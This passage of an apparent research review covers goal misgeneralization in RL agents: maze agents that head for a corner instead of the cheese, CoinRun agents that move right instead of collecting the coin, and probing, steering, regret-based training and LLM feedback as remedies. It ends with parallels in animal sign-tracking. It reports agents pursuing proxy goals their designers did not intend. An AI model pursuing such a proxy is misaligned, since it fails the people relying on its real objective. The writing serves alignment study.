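For comparison, Taufeeque et al. traced how directions compete in a Sokoban network, which also has channels for up, down, left and right. When a box has two equally good routes, the channels for both directions start out about equally active on the box's square. The connections between them are negative, so the slightly stronger direction suppresses the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The Sokoban network can settle the competition gradually because it processes each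 frame several times, whereas the maze network has to do so in a single pass.

The ARENA researcher offered a "wild guess" about why the corner still has any influence. The mouse may have first learned to go to the corner and only later to look for the cheese, and training ended before the old tendency had disappeared. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* gives this some indirect support. Across more than 100 training sequences, goals that agents learned early could persist and influence later ones. The support is indirect because those agents trained on a series of tasks, while the maze agent trained on only one. Examining saved copies of the maze network from different stages of training would be a better test.

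### The corner in mazes without walls

If the network represents the corner as a target, the mouse should head for it from anywhere in a maze without inner walls. The 2024 follow-up that placed cheese in such mazes also tested them without cheese. The mouse clearly preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner of the maze. In the middle, its preferred moves had no consistent direction. Putting cheese in the top-right corner produced a sudden, clear pull towards it, but still not from everywhere in the maze.

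This is evidence against a corner target that works everywhere. The agent's tendency to go to the corner seems to depend on nearby edges or walls, which every square in an ordinary maze has. However, the agent was never trained on open mazes, so its behaviour in the middle of one may only reflect the unfamiliar layout.

The cheese's influence on moves was also local in these mazes, even though probes could detect the cheese from anywhere. The researcher had expected the later layers to represent the cheese only when it was close. They then trained probes to predict the distance between mouse and cheese, and identified a layer early in the last third of the convolutional network as a promising place for future edits. They didn't make those edits, so it isn't known whether changing the represented distance would change how far the cheese's influence reaches.

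### Why a network may not use what a probe can find

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_1$ is 1 when there is cheese and 0 when there isn't. A probe on this layer will detect the cheese perfectly. But if the next layer computes $0 \cdot h_1 + 3 \cdot h_2$, the value of $h_1$ has no effect on anything that follows.

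More generally, let $w$ be the direction in the layer that the probe uses and $u$ the direction that the next layer responds to. Moving the activations a distance $\delta$ along $w$ changes the next layer's response by

$$\delta\, (u \cdot w)$$

which is zero when the two directions are at right angles. Real networks also set negative numbers to zero between layers, so information can affect the output for some images and not for others. This could be why the cheese matters when the mouse is close and hardly at all when it is far away.

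As with the cheese, a probe may be detecting only what the input shows. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Probes trained on the agent's activations accurately predicted what it would pursue next, but so did probes trained on the raw observation. Using the activation probes' directions as steering vectors did not change what the agent pursued.

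Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained a copy of the agent to do something else, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained copy. The researcher interpreted this as strengthening goal-specific reflexes, since there was no sign of a general planner that could be pointed at any target. The maze network's tendency to go to the corner could similarly be stored in its weights rather than as a location marked in its activations.

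Robots that take spoken or written instructions are a much larger example. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot-control models on scenes with several objects within reach. In training, each scene was usually paired with one target object. When the researchers kept the scene but asked for a different object, the robot went for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of simulated trials and the requested one in 0.5 to 13 percent. Two of the models showed the same preference on physical robots.

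The models did use the instructions, since replacing one with an unrelated sentence reduced their success, in some tasks to below 5 percent. In the two models the researchers probed, a simple classifier could identify the object named in the instruction almost perfectly. Before fine-tuning on these tasks, the models' internal representations of instructions were organised mainly by the named object, and afterwards mainly by the scene. Jiang and colleagues say this is consistent with the failure but doesn't establish its cause. The robots' situation resembles the maze agent's because their training rarely required them to choose between the usual object and another.

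In other networks, information that a probe finds does control behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used probes to find directions for planned moves in a Sokoban agent. Adding these directions to the agent's memory made it form and carry out worse plans. The researchers also built levels to test whether such edits could make the agent find a good plan that it would otherwise miss.

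A probe may pick up more than the network uses. For Sokoban, Taufeeque et al. measured how often an edit made the agent take a chosen alternative move. For box movement, editing the channels directly worked 86.3 percent of the time, and editing along a probe's direction worked 82.5 percent of the time. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque et al. attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

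Attention weights, which record how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, can be misleading in a similar way. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested whether a navigation agent finds shortest paths through a set of 256 landmarks. In two separately trained agents, the landmark on the shortest path received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as chance would give it, but the landmark nearest the goal received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much as chance. The agents were attending to the area around the goal, not working out a route through the landmarks. Similarly, a signal in the maze network that seems to trace the route to the corner might only reflect what lies near the corner.

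### A key-collecting agent that marks places

The multi-goal agent mentioned in the previous section comes from a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. It plays Heist, another Procgen game, where it must collect up to three keys in the order blue, green and red, and open the matching locks to reach a gem. The researcher trained a small network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, until it collected nearly all the available reward.

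The researcher replayed the same route through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. In two of the later layers, the average activations over an episode had almost the same shape for every object, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931.

The researcher then put the four objects at the ends of a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them. It went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52 percent of the time. It could still navigate the maze after either change. Edits to the first layer worked best for steering the agent to the gem, which it then chose up to half the time.

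This is probably because the negative regions mark the places the agent still has to visit, and fade as it collects the keys. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising every activation would then mimic a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads to the red key, which the researcher was also unsure about.

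A second experiment gives better evidence because it uses activation values that occur in normal play. The researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, without blocking any path, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the other three held. Zeroing only 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These channels therefore mark places to go, regardless of the object there.

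Most of these results come from one saved copy of one network. The general pattern appeared in copies from other stages of training, but individual channels had different roles, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The network is smaller than the maze network and had to learn a sequence of targets, which may be why it reuses channels instead of giving each object its own.

The Heist agent's preference for the blue key is a habit from training, since the key was useless in a maze without locks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model moving through a text grid also picked up a key in 17 percent of runs where there was no door to open. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. It had probably learned from text that keys are worth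 collecting, whereas the Heist agent learned the order of its keys from reward.

A variant of the zeroing experiment could test whether the maze network has a corner target. It would replace the activations around the top-right corner with those typical of an unimportant part of the maze, leaving the walls and cheese unchanged. If the mouse stopped going to the corner but could still find cheese elsewhere, the network probably represents the corner as a location. If the mouse kept going up and right, a habit of moving in those directions would be the more likely explanation.

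## Why training favours place over object, and what changes it

When the coin is always at the end of the level, or the cheese is always in the corner, the agent earns the same reward whether it pursues the object or the place. Something other than reward must therefore determine which one it learns to pursue.

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training but behave differently in the test. Which one the agent ends up with depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others. They stress that this framework doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, only that more than one is possible.

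Greater variety in the levels doesn't help unless it separates the coin from the end of the level. *Network Randomization* (2019) reports 34 backgrounds, 6 types of ground and 9 moving obstacles in the original CoinRun. The platforms vary too, but the coin is always at the end.

### Proposed reasons for the bias

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended objective. They suggest it may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network favours for some other reason. The proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

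Both reasons seem to fit CoinRun. An agent has to recognise a small object to go for the coin, but it can move right without recognising anything. It can also move right at almost every step, while it reaches a coin at most once per level.

Going right also takes simpler actions. Pressing right is a good move nearly everywhere, and even a policy that saw only blank images collected the coin in about half of ordinary levels. An agent could therefore discover very early in training that moving right leads to reward. After that, most of its failures would come from saws, enemies and chasms, so training would mainly teach it to survive them. Recognising the coin could save it a few steps at most, which would hardly matter because reward is discounted so little per step.

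This account is plausible, but Langosco and colleagues presented their reasons as expectations and did not test them separately. One test would be to save copies of the network throughout training and check whether the agent learns to move right before it learns to respond to the coin.

It is less obvious that the corner is a simpler feature than the cheese. A single filter can pick out the yellow cheese, while nothing marks the corner, and the corner's position in the image depends on the size of the maze. But the routes to the corner may be simpler to learn, because the network only has to learn how walls affect the way to one destination, rather than to every square where the cheese could be.

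To illustrate the role of density, Langosco and colleagues use a third game, Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and uses up one key on each. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

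We can't learn much about density from the experiment with keys and chests. Keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth collecting, and an agent could learn to collect them all for that reason alone. Density might still explain the behaviour, since the agent picks up keys more often than it opens rewarded chests, or at least earlier.

### Simple goals or early goals?

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that grew out of a summer school discussion, suggests that training favours the "simpler" goal, meaning the one that takes the fewest parameters to specify. For example, a network with only three parameters can be represented as a point in three-dimensional space. The networks that pursue a given goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter and a line if it fixes two. A search that starts at a random point and moves to a nearby solution is more likely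 to hit the surface than the line.

The writers ran no experiments, though they suggested some, such as setting random parts of a network to random values to see whether complicated goals break more easily. Their CoinRun example also has a problem, because it compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal contains the first, so it is bound to be more complicated. The more important comparison is with "go to the coin", and they need another reason to count that goal as more complicated than going to the end.

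A commenter suspected that what matters is the order in which an agent learns things, rather than how many networks implement each goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* also looks at how goals develop over training. It proposes that a few hidden variables that change predictably during training can describe an agent's goals, an idea it takes from Rescorla's models of animal learning.

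The two suggestions could lead to different predictions. If only simplicity mattered, an agent that first learned to collect randomly placed coins should drift towards "move right" once the coin was always at the end of the level. If order mattered more, the agent should keep going for coins.

### Making a proxy more prominent

There is one direct test of whether agents favour a proxy that is more prominent in their input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse agent to collect cheese in mazes that also contained a dish. The cheese was on the dish in most training mazes, but the two were usually apart in the test mazes. Touching either ended the episode, but only the cheese earned a reward.

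The agent received a stack of grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture. One grid marked the position of the cheese, and $D$ identical grids marked the position of the dish, so the researchers could make the dish more prominent without changing the task. With one grid for each object, agents given ordinary training learned to seek the cheese fairly well, even when few mazes had the cheese and dish in different places. Adding dish grids made the agents significantly more likely to go for the dish.

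A toy calculation shows why extra copies might have this effect. Suppose that a unit in the network adds up its inputs, with weight $w_c$ on the cheese grid and weights $w_1, \dots, w_D$ on the dish grids. When the cheese is on the dish, all these grids contain a one on the same square, so every weight receives the same update. If the weights all start at zero and reach $w$, the unit responds to each object alone as follows:

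$$\text{cheese alone} = w, \qquad \text{dish alone} = D\,w$$

The main experiments used $D = 6$, so the dish would account for six sevenths of the unit's response, or about 86 percent. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals overshadowing. A real network is much more complicated, but the experiments are good evidence that prominence matters. They don't show that prominence is why Maze agents learn the place instead of the cheese, because the cheese and the dish are both objects.

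### Colour against shape

In another experiment, the competing features were colour and shape rather than place and object. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 runs, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent therefore seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines, although the training reward was consistent with both.

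Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this test while preparing *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent, which made line objects vanish from the agent's view about half the time and gems only about 20 percent of the time. When the red line was invisible, the agent wasn't choosing between it and the gem, so the 89 percent is weaker evidence of a preference for the gem than it seems.

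They fixed this by using 5 × 5 mazes with no dead ends and redrawing the objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In their first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line while others still went for the gem.

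The explanation seems to be that the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on red detects only the yellow gem, while one that relies on green can detect both the gem and the green line, which also has the right shape.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between red and green explained 56 percent of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

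The other results are harder to explain. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, although the researchers had expected them to agree because they had only one colour channel to use.

These results show that when two preferences are nearly tied, agents with the same training end up with different ones. The preference for place doesn't vary this way. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a different training algorithm and a network with memory gave the same result on average over 10 seeds. So place probably has a real advantage in these games when nothing in training counts against it.

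### How many coins have to move

Langosco and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to train CoinRun agents on some levels where the coin is not at the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made agents much better at seeking it, and larger shares helped more.

The improvement is surprising given how little reward was at stake. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that an agent trained in the usual way collected 59 percent of randomly placed coins, mostly by running into them. If 2 percent of levels had randomly placed coins and the agent collected every coin on the rest, it would lose an average of only about 0.08 points out of 10 per level.

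However, missed coins take up a disproportionate share of training, because a level where the agent misses the coin and survives runs to the limit of 1,000 steps. Suppose that an ordinary level takes 150 steps. The agent would miss the coin in about 8 of every 1,000 levels, but those levels would fill about 5 percent of its training steps. For most of those steps, it would be at the far end receiving no reward while the critic predicted one, so the training algorithm would have many chances to correct both outputs.

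Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, instead of how often it moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. Although that range is narrow, about two thirds of the training levels must have had the coin before the end, because they placed coins in steps of 10 percent of the level's length.

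They also tested their original agent, trained with the coin at the end, on levels with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward as with a visible one, which suggests that seeing the coin made little difference. Langosco and colleagues' agents did slightly better than an invisible-coin baseline, so the coin's weak influence may vary between agents or training methods.

### Why location lasts longer in Maze

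Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese was placed during training in Maze, from 1 to 16. Larger regions made the agent better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but it kept using location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese's position when the region is larger than 1.

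Heading for the corner loses little reward during training, which makes the behaviour less surprising. When the cheese is placed within a 10 × 10 region at the top right, a mouse could head for the corner and turn towards the cheese when it gets close. It would still get the cheese every time, and even a detour of 20 steps would reduce its reward by only about 0.2 points out of 10. The corner is an imperfect guide in these mazes, but it is never badly misleading, because the cheese is never far from it.

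The results from Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow a closer comparison with CoinRun. One of their tasks, Cheese in the Corner, is a simplified Maze with 13 × 13 squares and random blocks for walls. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner during training, but in a small share of mazes it could be anywhere. The table compares how much variation each experiment used.

| Task | Change to the training levels | Result of ordinary training |
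|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin anywhere in 2% of levels | Much better at getting coins |
| CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | Coin in the last 20% of the level | Gets coins anywhere |
| Maze (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese in a region near the corner | Still uses location until the region is quite large |
| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese anywhere in some mazes | Needs about 10% of mazes |
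| Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese and dish apart in some mazes | Needs about 1% of mazes |

The two CoinRun experiments suggest that agents can learn to pursue the coin when its position varies either rarely but widely or often but narrowly. Neither approach worked as easily in the mazes. One likely reason is that the camera follows the character in CoinRun but is fixed in Maze. In CoinRun, a coin just ahead looks much the same near the start of a level as near its end, so an agent that has learned to touch coins in the last fifth of the level can use the same response anywhere. In Maze, cheese near the bottom left appears in a part of the image where the agent has never seen cheese.

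A CoinRun agent can usually keep moving right and adjust a jump when it sees a coin, whereas a maze agent may have to pick the correct branch while the cheese is still far away.

These explanations are guesses, because no experiment in the table varied both games in the same way. The agents also differ in their inputs, and Shah and colleagues used a network with memory. A better test would be to train the same network on both games, with the object placed anywhere in 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of levels, and then repeat the CoinRun runs with a fixed camera that shows the whole level.

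Results from other kinds of agent also suggest that there is no universal threshold. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied AI agents that learned through reinforcement learning when to use tools. The agents learned to rely on superficial cues in their prompts, and did so more when the cues appeared with the task more often. The habit largely disappeared once the correlation fell below about 80 percent. An extra, frequent reward for using tools only when necessary eliminated it. This fits the idea that dense feedback matters, but the extra reward also separated the cue from the need for a tool, so we can't tell which change helped.

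### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a failure that occurs in few levels costs the agent little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train against the worst case instead. They measure an agent's failure on a level by its *regret*, the difference between what the best possible policy would earn there and what the agent earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

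Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ is the level, and $V$ is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of training levels can separate the cheese from the corner. A policy that always goes for the corner has no regret on the other levels and a regret of at most 1 on these, so its average regret is

$$G(\pi;\text{training}) \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha$$

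Real training only gets within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training could produce the corner-seeking policy, even if that policy does very badly after the cheese moves. The theorem leaves out inductive biases, so it doesn't show how likely this result is or why an agent would favour the corner.

An adversary could choose the training levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent goes for the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the failure is no longer rare in training. A policy that solves every maze as well as possible has zero regret on all of them, so the best worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

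The adversary should look for high regret rather than low reward. When the researchers tried an adversary that looked for low reward, about 80 percent of the mazes it stored in most Cheese in the Corner runs had no route to the cheese. The agent can't learn anything from such mazes, and their regret is zero, so an adversary looking for regret quickly discards them.

In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and presents them again. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. The regret estimates used either the exact best possible score or the best score the agent had ever achieved on that level.

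In Cheese in the Corner, all the versions of regret-based training taught agents to go for the cheese when 1 percent of mazes had it outside the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret did well at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000. Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the program had to test levels before choosing them.

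Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, it gradually helped when 1 in 1,000 mazes separated the cheese from the dish. When such mazes were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

### Where the regret method failed

The standard version of ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting position, but not the cheese. If no training maze had the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could not create one, and the agent continued to go to the corner. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese, it worked even without any such mazes at the start. But a designer who thought of allowing that edit could also have randomised the cheese's position from the beginning. ACCEL is more useful when a level generator can already produce the important cases but does so very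 rarely.

Choosing levels by regret also failed in the researchers' version of Keys and Chests when the program had to estimate regret from past scores. Chests were scarce in the levels that mattered, so the agent rarely reached a high score there by chance. The program therefore underestimated how much better the agent could do and chose the wrong levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

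When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of one maze fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares, some of the successful agents did well on most squares but badly on a few. The simple guarantee also assumes the agent can see the whole level, as in Maze. It is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun, because there may be no policy with zero regret everywhere.

### Adding a judgement from outside the game

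Another approach keeps the training levels unchanged and gets information about the intended goal from elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a maze agent's training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo text descriptions of the agent's runs. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4's response included the observation that the location and the cheese were impossible to tell apart.

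The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model to predict these choices and used it as the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. This improved the agent's performance on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten training region sizes they tried, with the largest improvement at size 4.

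Feedback did not help when the cheese was always on the corner square, because even a perfect reward model would reward the same behaviour as before. The mazes where the agent continued to train had to vary at least a little.

Armstrong and colleagues also used an outside judgement, but let their agent, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), learn in the new levels. After ordinary CoinRun training, it explored 50 levels with the coin moved and recorded the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person chose "get the coin". The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using its own estimate of that goal as the reward.

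The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin, while the ordinary agent jumped against the end wall. This is better evidence of coin-seeking than the averages, because an agent that only moves right would never turn back. The more than fourfold improvement that Armstrong and colleagues describe is in the margin over the simple policy, which rose from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

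The comparison with the ordinary agent is also uneven. The ACE agent had practised on moved-coin levels, though it received no true reward there, while the ordinary agent had never seen one. The ACE agent also received the last two frames and a record of its actions instead of a single frame. The lead researcher works for Aligned AI, which owns the algorithm and so has a stake in the result. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. A useful control would give an ordinary agent the same inputs and extra practice, with "go to the right" as its reward, to see how much of the improvement comes from choosing the correct goal.

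## What cue capture means in animals and people

Cue capture brings together two lines of psychology research. The first is on *sign-tracking*, in which an animal approaches and handles a signal of reward instead of going to where the reward arrives. The second is on *value-driven attentional capture*, in which something that used to signal a reward draws a person's attention during an unrelated task.

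The animal research distinguishes two training procedures. In *Pavlovian* conditioning, a signal comes before a reward that arrives whatever the animal does. In *instrumental* conditioning, the animal has to do something to get the reward, such as press a lever. Sign-tracking is puzzling because the animal acts as if it had to work for the reward when it doesn't.

### Pigeons that peck a light

Brown and Jenkins (1968) placed pigeons in a box with a small disc on the wall, called a key, that lit up shortly before grain arrived in a feeder below it. The birds didn't need to peck the key to get the grain. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, recount that 68 of the 70 birds pecked it at least once during 160 trials. Most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40.

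Accidental reward from the grain could explain why a bird keeps pecking but not why it first pecks, so Brown and Jenkins compared how soon the first peck came under different conditions. Birds started pecking sooner when the light came before the grain than when it came after the grain or at unrelated times.

According to *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli*, the pecking developed out of other behaviour, such as exploring and investigating, and was not an instant reflex.

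The key was right above the feeder, so a bird that went to peck the key also moved towards the food. Hearst and Jenkins (1974) put the light and the feeder far apart in a long box. The pigeons still approached the light, even when they never got to eat directly afterwards.

Williams and Williams (1969) withheld the grain on every trial in which a pigeon pecked the lit key. All ten birds trained this way from the start still began to peck, and nine of them kept pecking. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, found that pigeons are sensitive to this kind of rule, though it doesn't eliminate the pecking.

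*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes similar failures in other animals. Some animals learned to drop an object into a chute for food, but later had trouble letting go of the object. In another experiment, chicks had to run away from food to reach it, and could not learn to do so. The chicks' case is slightly different because they were attracted to the food itself rather than to a signal of food.

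### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the food

Most recent work uses rats. A lever slides into the cage for eight seconds, then retracts, and a food pellet drops into a nearby cup. Pressing the lever does nothing. Some rats, the *sign-trackers*, run to the lever and press or gnaw it until it retracts, and only then go to the cup. Others, the *goal-trackers*, go to the cup as soon as the lever appears and wait there.

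The animals' behavior toward the lever depends partly on the reward. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which rats licked and gnawed a lever that signalled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that signalled pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain.

Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled data from 1,878 rats to find out how common each type is. They gave each rat a score from −1 (always the cup) to +1 (always the lever), by averaging three measures taken while the lever was out:

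- the number of lever presses minus the number of cup entries, divided by the total of both
- the share of trials with a lever press minus the share with a cup entry
- how much sooner the rat reached the lever than the cup, as a fraction of the eight seconds.

For example, a rat with 60 lever presses and 20 cup entries scores 0.5 on the first measure. By the fourth and fifth days of training, 35 percent of rats scored at least 0.5 and 30 percent scored −0.5 or below. The remaining 35 percent divided their time between lever and cup. The researchers call their cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary", but the scores formed two clusters near the extremes.

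Both types learned at about the same speed, and rats that received the lever and the food at unrelated times learned neither response. The goal-trackers had therefore also learned that the lever signaled food, and they used it to time a visit to the cup.

### What gives a cue incentive value

Meyer and colleagues distinguish a cue that only predicts reward from one with *incentive value*, which has become attractive in itself. They look for three signs of incentive value.

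A cue with incentive value attracts approach, as the lever does in sign-trackers. It also works as a reward in itself, so an animal will learn something new to get it. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, tested this by giving rats two holes to poke their noses into. Poking one made the lever appear briefly, without food, and poking the other did nothing. Both types of rat preferred the hole that produced the lever, but the preference was stronger in the rats prone to sign-tracking. In two other datasets that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, a rat's score correlated with its willingness to work for the lever at 0.62 and 0.64.

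The remaining mark is that the cue increases other behaviour aimed at getting reward. Lewon and Domjan describe an early experiment in which Estes played rats a tone before food, then separately taught them to press a lever for food. When he later played the tone while the lever was available, the rats pressed more, although pressing no longer produced food.

These marks don't always occur together. A tone can make rats work harder without attracting them, because they usually go to the food cup when they hear it. A light can attract rats so strongly that it draws them away from the lever they are supposed to press, so researchers who study the energizing effect usually prefer sounds.

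### Why the cue needs a location

An animal can approach a cue only if it can tell where the cue is, so it matters whether the cue is a light or a sound. In an experiment that Lewon and Domjan describe, Cleland and Davey signalled food to rats with either a light in one spot or a clicker. The rats approached the light but explored the food cup when they heard the clicker. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* (2019) likewise uses a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking.

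Location probably matters, rather than vision as such. Meyer and colleagues quote much older observations of dogs that heard a bell before food. Some moved slightly towards the bell before backing up to eat, while others kept their eyes on the food pan.

### Dopamine and the two kinds of rat

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is central to reward learning. On one influential theory, bursts of dopamine signal a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. At first, an unexpected pellet triggers a burst. As the animal learns to expect the pellet, the burst shifts to the lever, which is now the earliest sign that food is coming. On a rival theory, dopamine gives the cue its incentive value.

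The two theories are hard to separate in animals that both predict the food and find the lever attractive. Flagel and colleagues avoided this problem by using rats from two lines bred over 20 generations, one prone to sign-tracking and the other to goal-tracking. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, during six days of training.

In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as the prediction-error theory predicts. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food persisted and did not shift to the lever, although these rats had learned just as well that the lever predicted food. Each group had only five rats, but the researchers found the same pattern in eleven ordinary rats.

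They then gave selectively bred rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, during seven training sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of response while it was active, so an eighth session without it tested what the rats had learned. The sign-trackers still didn't approach the lever, as if they had never come to find it attractive. The goal-trackers went straight to the cup, so they had learned normally while on the drug without showing it.

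Flagel and colleagues probably draw too sharp a distinction when they conclude that dopamine is necessary for learning to sign-track but not for learning to goal-track. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* reports that blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired the learning of both responses, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking. Still, the review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) cites newer experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons with light while the cue was present disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

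So an animal can know that a cue predicts reward without being drawn to the cue. Showing that the animal has learned this prediction isn't enough to show cue capture.

### Coloured shapes that slow people down

In people, signals of reward can draw attention. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had 26 people search for a red or green target among other colours and report whether a line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer on a red target paid 5 cents 80 percent of the time and 1 cent otherwise, while green had the opposite odds. The other half had the colours swapped. The task ran for 1,008 trials.

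In the test, the participants looked for the one shape that differed from the rest. They no longer earned money, the target was never red or green, and the researchers told everyone to ignore colour. On half the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green.

| Training | No red or green shape | Low-reward colour | High-reward colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
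| 240 trials with doubled rewards | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| The same 240 trials, 4 to 21 days earlier | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The high-reward colour slowed responses by about 16 milliseconds. The effect was small, and errors didn't increase significantly, but it recurred in a second group and was still there when 19 of that group's 24 members came back days later.

The slowing disappeared when Anderson and colleagues gave ten other people the same training for a flat payment, without a reward after each answer, so practice at finding the colours does not seem to explain it. They also found that people were 66 milliseconds slower to find a target where a high-reward colour had just been than in other places. This suggests that attention had gone to that spot, rather than the colour slowing responses everywhere.

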